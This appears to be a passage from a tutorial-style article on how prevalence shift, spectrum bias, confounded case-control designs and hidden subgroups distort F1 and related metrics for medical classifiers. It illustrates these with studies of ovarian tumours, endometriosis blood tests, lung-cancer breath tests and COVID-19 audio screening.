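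ADNEX is a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Van Calster and colleagues report its results on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. At a cut-off of 10% risk, the model flagged 414 of those 434 women and 164 of the 460 with a benign tumour, for an F1 of 0.82. Suppose a clinic uses it where only 10% of tumours are malignant. Among 1,000 women there, the model would flag, at the same rates, about 95 of the 100 with a malignant tumour and about 321 of the 900 with a benign one. PPV would fall from 72% to 23%, and F1 from 0.82 to 0.37.

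The correction assumes that the clinic uses the same cut-off as the study and that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change. It also needs a decent estimate of prevalence. For the invented classifier, PPV would be 4% at a prevalence of 0.5% and 16% at a prevalence of 2%, so a clinic unsure which of these applies can't reliably estimate what share of its alarms will be false.

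The specificity estimate also has to be reliable, and small studies do worst here. Suppose a model flags none of the 50 controls in a test set. The paper can report a specificity and a PPV of 100%, but zero false alarms among 50 controls is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, with a sensitivity of 90% and a prevalence of 1%, only about one in nine flagged patients would have the condition.

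### Thirty image classification tasks

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, measured how much a change in prevalence affects real models. They collected 30 public medical image classification tasks, including X-rays, MRI scans, microscope slides and pictures from inside the gut, with between 1,200 and 121,583 images each. For each task they trained a neural network and tested it on a balanced set of images. They then simulated clinical use by running the network on held-out images, after removing some so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest.

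F1 in the simulated clinic differed from F1 on the balanced test set by as much as 0.46. The formula predicts this kind of change. With one positive for every ten negatives, the invented classifier's F1 would fall by 0.28. Accuracy and the Matthews correlation coefficient, another summary of the four counts, also changed substantially. Balanced accuracy and AUROC (the probability that a model scores a random positive above a random negative) gave reliable estimates throughout.

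The models' predicted risks were also wrong, and the error grew with the shift in prevalence. When a model trained on balanced data gives patients a score of 90%, similar patients in that data had 9 to 1 odds of having the condition. In a clinic with 1% prevalence, those odds shrink by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11, so the real risk is 8%. The usual fix, temperature scaling, divides all the model's raw outputs by one number. Godau and colleagues got good agreement between predicted and observed risks only when they also added a correction for each class and weighted the classes by their expected frequency in the clinic.

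For the same reason, the cut-offs that Godau and colleagues tuned on the balanced test images for the 24 two-class tasks were no longer the best ones after the shift. The standard alternative is to choose the class with the highest score, which means a cut-off of 0.5 when there are two classes. Once they had corrected the scores, this worked for accuracy but not for F1 or the Matthews correlation. Correcting the scores reduced the number of wrong decisions, with all errors weighted equally, by 25% on average.

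They propose estimating the clinic's prevalence from medical records or epidemiological studies, correcting the scores, and judging the model by its expected cost. Expected cost adds up each kind of error, weighted by its harm and by the clinic's prevalence. This method needs no new labelled images, and it still worked when their prevalence estimate was slightly wrong. They still consider it essential to test the model on the clinic's own data.

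Few researchers seem to take any of these steps. Godau and colleagues found 53 papers from 2020 to early 2023 that used the same data, and only one mentioned correcting the scores. About three quarters didn't report a method for turning scores into decisions.

The experiment isolates the effect of prevalence. All the images for a task came from one collection, and the simulated clinic differed only in how many images of each class were kept, so sensitivity and specificity at a fixed cut-off were stable by design. Real hospitals also differ in their scanners and patients. A ratio of ten to one is mild compared with the 1% prevalence of many screening programmes.

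### The dispute over metrics for rare conditions

Because F1 changes so much with prevalence, it is natural to consider a different metric. Researchers have argued about which one to use for more than a decade, mostly about two curves that show how performance changes as the cut-off moves from strict to lenient. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate, 1 − Sp, and the area under it is called AUROC. The precision-recall curve plots PPV against sensitivity, and the area under it is called AUPRC.

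In an influential paper, *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argued that ROC plots can mislead when positives are rare, because of "an intuitive but wrong interpretation of specificity". On a ROC plot, the invented classifier's false-alarm rate of 10% looks good because it sits close to the left edge, but in the clinic 990 people would get a false alarm. A precision-recall plot at the clinic's prevalence would show the PPV of 8%.

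Ventura, Andrade and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Area Under the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve*, make a similar criticism using data from 17,018 patients admitted to 41 Brazilian hospitals with COVID-19. Their model predicted which patients would need dialysis, and 9.5% did. Its AUROC was 0.928, but at a cut-off of 50% risk it identified only 37% of the patients who needed dialysis, and its PPV was 54%. A hospital without dialysis machines that relied on the model at that cut-off would have transferred too few patients in time.

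This serious failure came from the 50% cut-off. When the cut-off was lowered to 10%, the same model found 84% of the dialysis patients with a PPV of 40%. The model had already ranked the patients well, as its AUROC indicated. AUROC only measures ranking, so it could not have shown that 50% was a bad cut-off.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that AUROC is not misleading when a condition is rare. It measures how well a model separates people with the condition from people without it, whether the condition is rare or common. In their view, AUPRC mixes this separation with prevalence and, like F1, ignores true negatives, which are usually relevant in medicine. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reach the same conclusion about AUROC using simulations and a real case.

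In the coeliac study, Alam and colleagues kept all 465 cases and randomly discarded people without the disease until prevalence rose from 1% to 10%. AUROC stayed at about 80%, but AUPRC rose from 5% to 35% even though the model was the same. A reader comparing two papers by AUPRC could wrongly conclude from such a difference that one model was better.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, explain what separates the two areas mathematically. Take each positive patient in turn, use that patient's score as the cut-off, and note the false-alarm rate (FPR) and the share of all patients flagged. Then

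AUROC = 1 − average of FPR

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − π) × average of (FPR / share flagged)

A model that guesses has a false-alarm rate equal to the share of patients it flags, so its AUPRC equals the prevalence, while its AUROC is 0.5. Apart from the (1 − π) term, the two areas differ only in the division by the share flagged. That division makes errors among the highest-scoring patients affect AUPRC much more. Correcting a wrongly ordered pair of patients with neighbouring scores raises AUPRC by an amount roughly proportional to the PPV at that cut-off divided by the share flagged. If PPV were the same at both cut-offs, a correction where the model flags 1% of people would raise AUPRC 50 times as much as one where it flags 50%. A useful model has a higher PPV at the stricter cut-off, so the ratio is larger still. Every such correction raises AUROC by the same amount.

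Whether to use AUPRC should depend on which errors matter, not just on how rare the condition is. If a hospital can only act on the few highest scores, and false alarms are expensive, AUPRC sensibly gives the most weight to errors among those scores. If the aim is to avoid missing a treatable cancer, the patients who matter most are those who have the condition but score low, and AUPRC gives them the least weight. Screening for rare diseases often has this second aim, which weakens the common advice to prefer AUPRC for rare diseases.

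McDermott and colleagues also found that choosing a model by AUPRC can unfairly favor groups with higher prevalence. In a simulation with one group at 5% prevalence and another at 1%, they repeatedly picked the best of 15 random changes to a model's ranking. When they picked by AUROC, the ranking improved in both groups. When they picked by AUPRC, it improved in the higher-prevalence group and got worse in the other. Results on four public data sets fit this pattern when the groups' prevalences differed a lot and were mixed otherwise. They also searched more than 1.5 million papers with the help of a language model and found that papers claiming AUPRC is superior often gave no source or cited papers that don't argue for it.

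The defenders of AUROC have the stronger argument about what it measures, but they don't claim that a high value makes a model useful. For example, dividing every risk that ADNEX predicts by 100 would leave both areas unchanged, but no woman would reach the 10% risk threshold for more extensive surgery.

### Matthews correlation and balanced accuracy

Two other measures often come up as replacements for F1, and both use all four counts. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation between the model's flags and the patients' true status. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and in terms of the counts it is

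MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Supporters of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) recommend it for every field of science because it is high only when sensitivity, specificity, PPV and negative predictive value are all high. Unlike F1, it also stays the same when the positive and negative labels are swapped. But it depends on prevalence. For the invented classifier, it is 0.80 at 50% prevalence, 0.62 at 10% and 0.26 at 1%. Li objects that with very rare conditions MCC tends to cluster near zero even for models with high overall accuracy. Van Calster and colleagues find its values hard to interpret, and few clinicians could say what an MCC of 0.26 means for a particular patient.

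Balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, is 0.90 for the invented classifier at any prevalence. Li considers this kind of stability an advantage. In a simulation of 156 data scenarios with 18 metrics, metrics that depended less on prevalence gave more consistent evaluations of models, and AUROC was the most consistent. That is a good reason to use such metrics to compare models across studies. But a clinic can't use balanced accuracy to tell how many flags will be false alarms, since it is the same whether 1 in 10 flags is wrong or 11 in 12 are.

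Balanced accuracy also implies a judgement about harm, but the prevalence sets it rather than anyone's choice. In the clinic, where 100 patients have the condition and 9,900 do not, finding one more patient raises sensitivity by 1/100, and one more false alarm lowers specificity by 1/9,900. One missed patient therefore counts as much as 99 false alarms. At 50% prevalence, one missed patient counts as much as one false alarm.

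| Measure | At 50% prevalence | At 1% prevalence | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 90% | 8% | How many patients the model missed |
| F1 | 0.90 | 0.15 | How many people it correctly left alone |
| MCC | 0.80 | 0.26 | Whether the errors were misses or false alarms |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 | How many flagged patients have the condition |

The table omits AUROC because it is calculated over a range of cut-offs and does not show performance at the one a clinic would use. Sensitivity and specificity at that cut-off, together with the clinic's prevalence, are enough to calculate every number in the table.

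### Balancing the training data

Rare conditions also make training harder. If only one patient in 15 has the condition, a model can make few errors overall while missing nearly all the patients who have it. Many researchers respond by rebalancing the training data. Random undersampling discards negatives until the two groups are the same size, and random oversampling repeats positives. SMOTE, the synthetic minority oversampling technique, creates new positives by blending the data of similar existing ones. Reweighting instead keeps the data unchanged and makes errors on positives count more.

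Only the training data should be balanced. If someone balances the data before setting the test set aside, the test set has a prevalence of 50% and F1 rises for the reasons given above. Oversampling before the split makes the problem worse, because copies of the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets.

In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification* (May 2026), Chen, Su and colleagues compared methods for handling class imbalance with plain training. They used intensive care records to predict death, sentences from medical case reports to find drug side effects, and bone X-rays to find abnormalities. The datasets had between 5 and 14 negatives per positive, and the test sets kept those ratios. They also tried training neural networks to maximise F1 directly.

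Chen and colleagues found that undersampling lowered F1 in all eight models, and SMOTE lowered it in all four models they tried it on. For ordinary logistic regression, every method lowered F1, from 0.68 to between 0.50 and 0.62. Random oversampling raised F1 in four of the eight models, by between 0.005 and 0.037. The largest gain was for the language model BERT, whose F1 on the case reports rose from 0.74 to 0.78. Chen and colleagues recommend oversampling and reweighting for powerful models, which seems a little generous because several of the gains are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

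The effect was probably small partly because they chose each model's cut-off separately, to maximise F1 on validation data. Much of the effect of resampling comes from raising predicted risks so that more patients pass a fixed cut-off, and lowering the cut-off has the same effect. In the Brazilian study, Ventura and colleagues' model for predicting death had a gap of more than 20 points between specificity and sensitivity at a cut-off of 50%, and their best resampling method reduced it to about 4. Without resampling, lowering the cut-off to 20% gave a sensitivity of 88% and a specificity of 90%.

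Training BERT directly for F1 produced its highest F1, 0.78, but lowered its AUROC from 0.97 to 0.90. The model did better at the cut-off used to calculate F1 but ranked patients less accurately overall, so a hospital that needed a different cut-off could get worse results.

Resampling also distorts the predicted risks. A model trained on balanced data predicts as though half of all patients had the condition, so if the real prevalence is 1%, it will give an average patient a risk of about 50%. Chen and colleagues didn't measure this effect, but they cite a 2022 study by van den Goorbergh and colleagues, who found that resampling made the risks from logistic regression less reliable without improving the ranking of patients. Ventura and colleagues cite similar findings by Carriero and colleagues. Someone who knows the original ratio can correct the risks, but a clinician who sees "50% risk"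 on a screen can't tell whether anyone has.

### Whether sensitivity and specificity stay the same

Every correction described here changes the prevalence but holds sensitivity and specificity fixed. Textbooks support this by treating both as properties of the test itself, and randomly adding more people with or without the condition does leave them unchanged.

A real clinic's mix of patients doesn't change at random, so sensitivity and specificity may not stay the same when the share of patients with the condition changes. Van Amsterdam (2025), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, works out when it is reasonable to assume they do. In diagnosis, the disease usually causes the signs that the model reads, as when pneumonia causes a fever. If one hospital simply has more pneumonia than another, and the disease looks the same in both, sensitivity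 and specificity carry over, but the model's predicted risks need correcting.

Prognostic models, by contrast, usually predict a future event from its causes, such as a heart attack from age and cholesterol. A hospital with more heart attacks has them because its patients are older or sicker, and there the model's sensitivity and specificity can change even if its predicted risks stay accurate. The formula for F1 still holds, but using it requires that hospital's sensitivity and specificity, which nobody has measured yet.

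To test the theory, van Amsterdam reanalysed 1,170 external tests of 342 heart disease models. The change in AUROC between the original study and the later test varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones. This fits the theory, but only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models, so the ratio is uncertain.

Even for diagnosis, the assumption that sensitivity and specificity stay the same as prevalence changes is only approximate. Van Amsterdam cites a 2013 study by Leeflang and colleagues, *Variation of a Test's Sensitivity and Specificity with Disease Prevalence*, as evidence that both vary with prevalence across studies of diagnostic tests. Many diagnostic models also use risk factors such as age, which the disease doesn't cause. Patients tend to have milder or earlier disease where it is rare, which is a separate reason for results to change.

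The note reader at Massachusetts General Hospital had a sensitivity of 91% on balanced notes but only 62% on notes with realistic prevalence. If the invented classifier lost as much sensitivity in clinical use, it would miss 39 of the 100 patients with the condition instead of 10. Its F1 would fall only from 0.15 to 0.11, because at that prevalence false alarms make up most of the formula's denominator.

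## How the choice of cases and controls changes the result

The correction for prevalence only works if a model has the same sensitivity and specificity in the clinic as on its test set, and that depends on who was in the test set. A model that reads chest X-rays might easily tell intensive care patients with pneumonia from healthy students, yet confuse pneumonia with heart failure, which is the distinction a doctor needs help with. Testing it on only those two groups could give a high F1 even if the test set matched the clinic's prevalence.

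### Recruiting one group or two

In a case-control design, researchers recruit people they already know to have a condition, the cases, and separately recruit people without it, the controls, deciding how many of each to include. The invented classifier's test set of 500 cases and 500 controls is an example. In a cohort study, researchers enrol every patient who arrives with a suspected condition over some period as a single group, run the model on all of them, and then use the best available test to find out who has the condition. Patients enrolled this way are called consecutive.

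Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call the design with separate recruitment "two-gate" because cases and controls enter the study through different admission criteria. In a single-gate study everyone meets the same criteria, usually a symptom or complaint. Researchers don't use these labels consistently, as a table in *Use of test accuracy study design labels in NICE's diagnostic guidance* shows (NICE advises England's health service on tests and treatments). Checking the methods section for how people without the condition entered the study is safer than relying on the label.

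A case-control study recruits people whose disease status is already known, while a cohort study recruits people before it is known. UCSF's textbook chapter *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy* warns that sampling cases and controls separately tends to select people whose disease status is more clear-cut than it is in clinical practice.

Selecting which patients to include can make a test look more accurate than it is, even when all of them are suspected of having the disease. In *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) compare studies in which emergency doctors used ultrasound to look for blood clots in the leg. A study of consecutive patients found a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 89%. Studies that didn't enrol consecutive patients reported a sensitivity of 100% and specificities between 92% and 100%. Pavlou and colleagues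 suggest that these studies could have left out complex cases, patients who were hard to scan and ambiguous results. The doctors' skill may also have differed.

### Spectrum bias

People with a condition range from barely affected to gravely ill, while those without it range from healthy to ill with something that looks much the same. Spectrum bias arises when a study covers only the parts of these ranges that are easy to tell apart. In case-control studies, according to Pavlou and colleagues, the cases tend to be "the sickest of the sick" and the controls the "healthiest of the healthy".

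Testing a classifier mostly on very sick patients raises its measured sensitivity. Suppose a classifier finds 96% of patients with advanced disease but only 66% of those with early disease. If 400 of the 500 cases in its test set are advanced, it finds 384 of them and 66 of the 100 early ones, for a sensitivity of 90%. In a clinic where the proportions are reversed, it would find 96 of 100 advanced cases and 264 of 400 early ones, for a sensitivity of 72%.

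Using very healthy people as controls raises measured specificity. Suppose the classifier responds partly to fatigue and weight loss, which are symptoms of the condition but also of many other illnesses. Few healthy volunteers have either symptom, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of them. Among patients who came to the clinic with these symptoms but don't have the condition, it wrongly flags 30%.

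The table shows how changing the controls affects F1. Sensitivity is 90% in both rows, and the counts are for 10,000 patients, 1,000 of whom have the condition.

| People without the condition | Specificity | False alarms | PPV | F1 at 10% prevalence | F1 at 50% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 90% | 900 | 50% | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Patients with similar symptoms | 70% | 2,700 | 25% | 0.39 | 0.82 |

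Prevalence is 10% in both rows of the fifth column, so the fall in F1 from 0.64 to 0.39 is due entirely to the change of controls. If the cases were also milder and sensitivity fell to 72%, F1 would be 0.33. On a balanced test set, the change of controls lowers F1 by only 0.08, which can make the problem look minor.

A reader can correct a published F1 for prevalence with the formula given earlier, but no formula can correct it for spectrum bias. The 70% can only come from testing the classifier on patients with similar symptoms, which a study whose controls were all healthy did not do.

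Pavlou and colleagues mention that some researchers prefer the term "spectrum effect" because the estimate from such a study is valid for the subgroup studied. Their example is the use of MRI to detect ruptured silicone breast implants. In a review of studies on this use, the diagnostic accuracy of MRI was 14 times higher in women with symptoms of a rupture than in women without any. The accuracy measured in women with symptoms is therefore reliable for such women, but not for a screening programme for women without symptoms.

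### How large the effect tends to be

The idea goes back to Ransohoff and Feinstein, who wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1978 that a test may look falsely good at both confirming and ruling out a disease unless the study includes a broad enough range of patients with and without it. Their examples were a blood test for bowel cancer that measures the protein carcinoembryonic antigen, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection. Both tests had raised doctors' hopes and then disappointed them, and Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that better-designed studies might have prevented this.

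The most quoted estimate of the effect's size comes from a 1999 review by Lijmer and colleagues of 184 studies of diagnostic tests. Pavlou and colleagues summarise it as a threefold overestimate of performance in case-control studies. That can't refer to sensitivity or specificity, since neither can triple from 50%. It refers to the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds of a flag among people with the condition divided by the odds of a flag among people without it:

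DOR = (Se / (1 − Se)) × (Sp / (1 − Sp))

The invented classifier has a diagnostic odds ratio of 9 × 9, or 81. Lijmer and colleagues compared studies of the same test and found that the ratio was on average 3.0 times as high when researchers had recruited cases and controls separately (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). If the 81 were inflated threefold, the true ratio would be 27. That could mean a sensitivity and specificity of about 84% each, or a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 75%. At 10% prevalence, F1 would then be about 0.51 or 0.43, compared with 0.64 from the study's figures. A threefold inflation therefore has a smaller effect than it sounds, but it is still enough to change a decision. The drop in specificity from 90% to 70% in the table above divides the odds ratio by 3.9, which is within Lijmer and colleagues' confidence interval.

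A later analysis of 31 meta-analyses, which Pavlou and colleagues also cite, found that studies without consecutive patients overestimated accuracy by 50%. On the same scale, that is roughly the difference between 90% and 88% for both sensitivity and specificity. The estimate for studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls was much larger, at almost five times, but only five studies used that design and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. *A systematic review classifies sources of bias and variation* found consistent evidence that case-control designs and several other study features affect accuracy, and that these effects were generally stronger for sensitivity than for specificity.

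These figures are all averages over many tests, most of which predate modern machine learning. The effect on any one model can be much larger or close to zero.

### A blood test for endometriosis

In *NMR-based serum metabolite and lipoprotein profiling for endometriosis*, Deng, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested the same kind of model against both sorts of control. In endometriosis, tissue like the lining of the womb grows outside it and often causes severe pain. Surgery is the usual way to confirm the disease, so a blood test would be very useful. The team at University Hospital Tübingen measured small molecules and fat-carrying particles in the blood of 301 women with surgically confirmed endometriosis. They compared these women with 100 women who had pelvic pain or similar symptoms but no sign of the disease at surgery, and with 129 healthy volunteers.

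For each comparison, they trained one model on age and body mass index alone and another on those two plus the full blood profile. They also tested the models on a cohort from a later period, whose samples a different team had processed. The cohort had 66 women with endometriosis, 17 with similar symptoms and 49 healthy volunteers. The figures are AUROCs.

| Comparison with endometriosis | Age and body mass index | With the blood profile added |
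|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 0.882 | 0.994 |
| Women with similar symptoms | 0.637 | 0.620 |
| Healthy volunteers, later cohort | 0.325 | 0.468 |
| Women with similar symptoms, later cohort | 0.510 | 0.500 |

The blood profile appears to distinguish endometriosis patients from healthy volunteers almost perfectly. But it added nothing to age and body mass index, which were also of little use, when the comparison was with the women a doctor would need to distinguish from those patients.

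The study doesn't report F1, but we can calculate it from the sensitivities and specificities. Deng and colleagues assumed a prevalence of up to 50% among women referred to a specialist. At 50%, the blood-profile model would have an F1 of 0.95 with healthy controls but 0.62 with symptomatic ones, which is lower than the 0.67 from flagging every woman.

Part of the explanation is spectrum bias. Sixteen blood measurements differed between endometriosis patients and healthy volunteers. Seven of these, mostly amino acids, also differed between symptomatic controls and healthy volunteers. No measurement differed reliably between endometriosis patients and symptomatic controls. Much of what the model picked up was probably related to pain or illness in general, or to being a hospital patient.

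Spectrum bias can't explain the result in the later cohort, though, because the model was again separating endometriosis patients from healthy women. In that cohort, whose healthy volunteers came from Tübingen, its AUROC fell from 0.994 to 0.468, which is no better than guessing. The original volunteers came from routine check-ups of working people in the Basque Country, while the patients came from a German hospital, where staff took blood at admission without asking them to fast. The two original groups also differed a great deal in age. The model had apparently learned differences between them that had little to do with endometriosis.

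To check the influence of age, Deng and colleagues pooled all the women from both periods and selected 96 patients and 96 healthy volunteers with similar ages and body mass indices. Age and body mass index no longer separated the groups (AUROC 0.442), but the blood profile still did (0.874). They take this as support for a signal in the blood beyond age and body mass index. There may be one, but matching women by age doesn't ensure that both groups come from the same hospitals, and most of the available healthy volunteers were still the Spanish ones.

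Surgery can miss endometriosis, so a few of the 100 symptomatic women used as controls may have had it, which would make any model look worse. That could explain a modest loss of accuracy, but hardly a fall from near-perfect to near-useless.

### How a model learns recruitment instead of disease

A confounder is something that differs between a study's cases and controls and affects the model's input, but isn't a sign of the disease. Age is the most common one. Suppose 450 of the 500 cases in the invented test set are over 60, and 450 of the 500 controls are under 60. A rule that flags everyone over 60 would find 450 cases and raise 50 false alarms, so its F1 would be 0.90, the same as the invented classifier's. The rule would flag every patient in a clinic for people over 60.

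If cases and controls differ in age, a model can learn to separate them by age without anyone programming it to do so. Training adjusts the model until its output agrees with the labels, using any feature that improves the agreement. If age affects blood measurements, scans or voice recordings, the model can use those effects even when it isn't given the patient's age. Testing on held-out data doesn't expose the problem, because those patients were recruited in the same way.

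Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing accuracy in breath testing for lung cancer*, used an electronic nose, a set of chemical sensors, to test the breath of 111 lung cancer patients and 44 healthy controls. The controls were health care workers at the same hospital. On what the researchers call an external validation set, the average AUROC was 0.96, and one model had a sensitivity of 88% and a PPV of 100%, for an F1 of 0.94. They conclude that electronic nose screening for lung cancer is "highly accurate".

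The patients' average age was 64 and the controls' was 33. If ages in both groups followed a bell curve with the reported spread, a randomly chosen patient would be older than a randomly chosen control about 98% of the time. Age alone would then have an AUROC of about 0.98, slightly better than the electronic nose. A third of the patients burned incense at home and none of the controls did. The sensors may have detected cancer, but the study does not rule out that they detected age or incense.

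The external validation set couldn't have revealed this because it was a random fifth of the same 155 people. Some of its controls may also have been artificial. The paper's accuracy figures fit a set with equal numbers of patients and controls, but a fifth of the 44 controls is only about nine people, and the team had balanced the data with artificial records generated by SMOTE. The team had also excluded five people whose tissue samples turned out not to show lung cancer. In practice, a breath test would have to tell people like these five apart from cancer patients.

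### Detecting COVID-19 from the sound of a voice

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams trained models to detect the infection from recordings of coughs, breathing or speech. In *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) found 93 papers, as of July 2022, reporting that this could work. In 75 of them the AUROC or F1 was above 0.75, and in 44 it was above 0.90. A phone app that accurate would have greatly helped public health.

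Researchers tested the idea on 67,842 people in England, 23,514 of whom had a positive laboratory test. Volunteers recorded themselves saying a sentence, breathing out sharply and coughing. When the researchers split the volunteers at random into training and test sets, as earlier papers had done, their best model had an AUROC of 0.846.

Most of the infected volunteers came from the national testing service, where people usually got a test because they had symptoms. Many of the uninfected ones came from a survey that tested a random sample of the population, most of whom felt fine. As a result, 96% of the infected volunteers had symptoms, compared with 27% of the uninfected ones. The gap was smaller in the general population because many infected people had no symptoms and many uninfected people had colds.

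Coppock and colleagues calculated how well a rule would do if it used no audio and flagged anyone with any symptom. The table adds the rule's F1 score, calculated from their percentages.

| Group | Infected people with symptoms | Uninfected people with symptoms | AUROC of the rule | F1 of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers in the study | 96% | 27% | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| General population, 2% infected | 65% | 20% | 0.73 | 0.11 |
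| Volunteers matched on symptoms | 93% | 93% | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Among the volunteers, the rule and the audio model have the same AUROC to two decimal places. The rule's F1 of 0.78 would also have been classed as good, like the results of the 75 papers.

The last row comes from matching, a standard way to control for confounders. The researchers built a test set with equal numbers of infected and uninfected people for every combination of age group, sex and symptoms. Symptoms cannot predict infection in such a group, so any predictive performance that remains must come from something else. On this set of 1,814 people, the audio model's AUROC fell to 0.619 (95% confidence interval 0.594 to 0.644). It was almost the same on another matched set of people who joined later. Unmeasured differences, such as the surroundings in which people made the recordings, may explain part of this remaining performance,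 although the researchers call their evidence on this inconclusive.

Matching can also remove real evidence of infection. A cough is a symptom of COVID-19, so a model that detects coughs is detecting an effect of the disease, but this doesn't raise its AUROC when cases and controls are matched on coughs. The matched AUROC therefore measures only whether the audio contains information about infection beyond what people can report themselves. This was the right thing to measure here, because asking someone whether they have a cough is easier than recording them. But 0.619 isn't an estimate of how well the model would do in the general population.

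Coppock and colleagues built another test set in which symptoms were as common as they would be in the general population. When 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, the audio model's AUROC was 0.733, and a model that used only reported symptoms and basic facts such as age reached 0.757. Combining the two gave 0.787, so the audio added a little. The gap was wider on data that another team had collected, where the symptoms model reached 0.79 and the audio model 0.68.

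The endometriosis and COVID-19 teams each compared their model with a much simpler one that used information already available. This comparison takes almost no extra work. If age or a question about symptoms does as well as the model, a high F1 reflects how the researchers recruited people more than the disease itself.

### Language models and clinical notes

The same problems can affect language models that classify clinical notes. A model that follows written instructions and wasn't trained on the study's labels can't learn recruitment differences the way the audio model did, but it can still score higher on a test set that makes the task easy.

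Excluding ambiguous patients can make a test set easier. Researchers need a label for every note, and they may be tempted to drop a note when two clinicians disagree about whether the patient has, say, early dementia. Suppose that 100 of the invented classifier's 500 positive notes and 100 of its 500 negative notes are unclear. In each group, it gets 60% of the unclear notes and 97.5% of the others right, which gives its usual 450 out of 500. Its F1 on all the notes is 0.90. If the researchers drop the unclear notes, its F1 rises to 0.975, although the classifier hasn't changed and a doctor would need it mostly for the dropped notes.

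Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of CT scans of the heart's arteries in which calcium in the vessel walls made some of the scans unreadable. The AUROC was 0.93 when the researchers counted every unreadable scan as an error, and between 0.96 and 0.99 when they handled these scans in other ways, such as leaving them out. Pavlou and colleagues recommend counting unreadable scans as errors and reporting the number of unclear results separately.

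Taking the controls from a different clinic can also inflate the F1 score. If the positive notes come from a memory clinic and the negative ones from an orthopaedic ward, a language model can do very well by recognising which kind of clinic a note came from. Memory clinic notes mention cognitive tests and worried relatives whether or not the patient turns out to have dementia. A model that flagged every memory clinic note and no others would have an F1 of 1.00 on this test set. In the memory clinic, if 30% of patients had dementia, the same model would flag all of them and have an F1 of 0.46. Notes can also contain more direct clues to the diagnosis, which clinicians leave in the record after making it.

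Two of the 2026 studies described earlier, both of which report F1, show how much the choice of notes matters. The note reader at Massachusetts General Hospital, which had an F1 of 0.93 on one set of notes, was much less sensitive on realistic notes than on balanced ones, possibly because the realistic set had subtler cases. Zhang and Beheshti used pairs of notes that differ by only one sentence, which amounts to matching on everything except the error. Real notes with and without errors differ in more ways, so the pairs may be harder than anything a hospital would see, but a model can use only the error itself to tell the paired notes apart.

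Pavlou and colleagues cite a more general objection by Park, that case-control tests of AI force a yes-or-no choice between patients who clearly have a disease and people who clearly don't, while real patients often have other illnesses, some of which imitate the disease.

### Subgroups hidden in the average

F1 can hide a serious failure even when the test set has the right mix of patients, because it is calculated over all of them together. Suppose 25 of the invented classifier's 500 cases have a rare, fast-moving form of the disease. The classifier finds only 5 of them, along with 445 of the other 475. Its sensitivity is still 90% and its F1 is still 0.90, though it misses four out of five of the patients who most need a quick diagnosis. Finding all 25 would raise F1 only to 0.92, so a team comparing versions by F1 might not notice the improvement.

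Han and Liu (2026), in *Liquid Biopsy and Nonendoscopic Biomarkers for Precision Early Detection of Esophageal Cancer*, review blood tests and similar methods for detecting oesophageal cancer. One blood test they describe had an overall sensitivity of 85.5% and a specificity of 95.3%, but its sensitivity was 77% for stage I cancers and 56% for stage 0, the earliest. Screening is meant to find cancers at these stages, when they are easiest to cure, so the overall figure overstates the test's sensitivity for the patients it is meant for. Han and Liu note that overall sensitivity was consistently higher than early-stage sensitivity across the studies they reviewed, because larger tumours release more material into the blood and ordinary clinical studies include many patients with large tumours.

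The hidden group can also be demographic. A model may do worse for older patients, for one sex or for an ethnic group that was rare in its training data, and the average will hardly change if the group is small. Sometimes the group is missing from part of the test set. The breath study had few if any older people without cancer, so its 100% specificity doesn't show how often the electronic nose would wrongly flag a healthy 65-year-old, even though older people are the most likely to be offered lung cancer screening.

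Sensitivity and specificity are better than F1 for comparing subgroups, because F1 differs between groups with different prevalence even if the model works equally well in both. Estimates from small groups are also uncertain. If a model detects 5 of 25 patients with the disease, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 9% to 39%, and even 39% is low enough to act on. If it detects 20 of 25, the range is about 61% to 91%.

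Sometimes checking subgroups reveals none in which the test works better. Deng and colleagues split the women in their comparison with symptomatic controls into five age bands and five bands of body mass index. The blood profile made no real difference in any band, so the test, which did poorly on average, didn't work in any of these groups either. Coppock and colleagues found that the audio model's AUROC was consistent with about 0.62 in every matched group they examined.

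### When case-control studies are good enough

Case-control studies are a sensible way to try out a new idea. If a model can't tell very sick patients from healthy people, it has little chance with the patients in between, and a small study can show this cheaply. Rutjes and colleagues say that spectrum effects may even be an advantage at this stage. Case-control studies don't always produce high scores. Han and Liu mention a study of small RNA molecules in the blood that found many differences between people with and without one type of gullet cancer, but the AUROC was only 0.62. The other main reason to use case-control studies is that some conditions are rare. A cohort study of a condition that affects one person in 10,000 would need millions of participants to find a few hundred cases.

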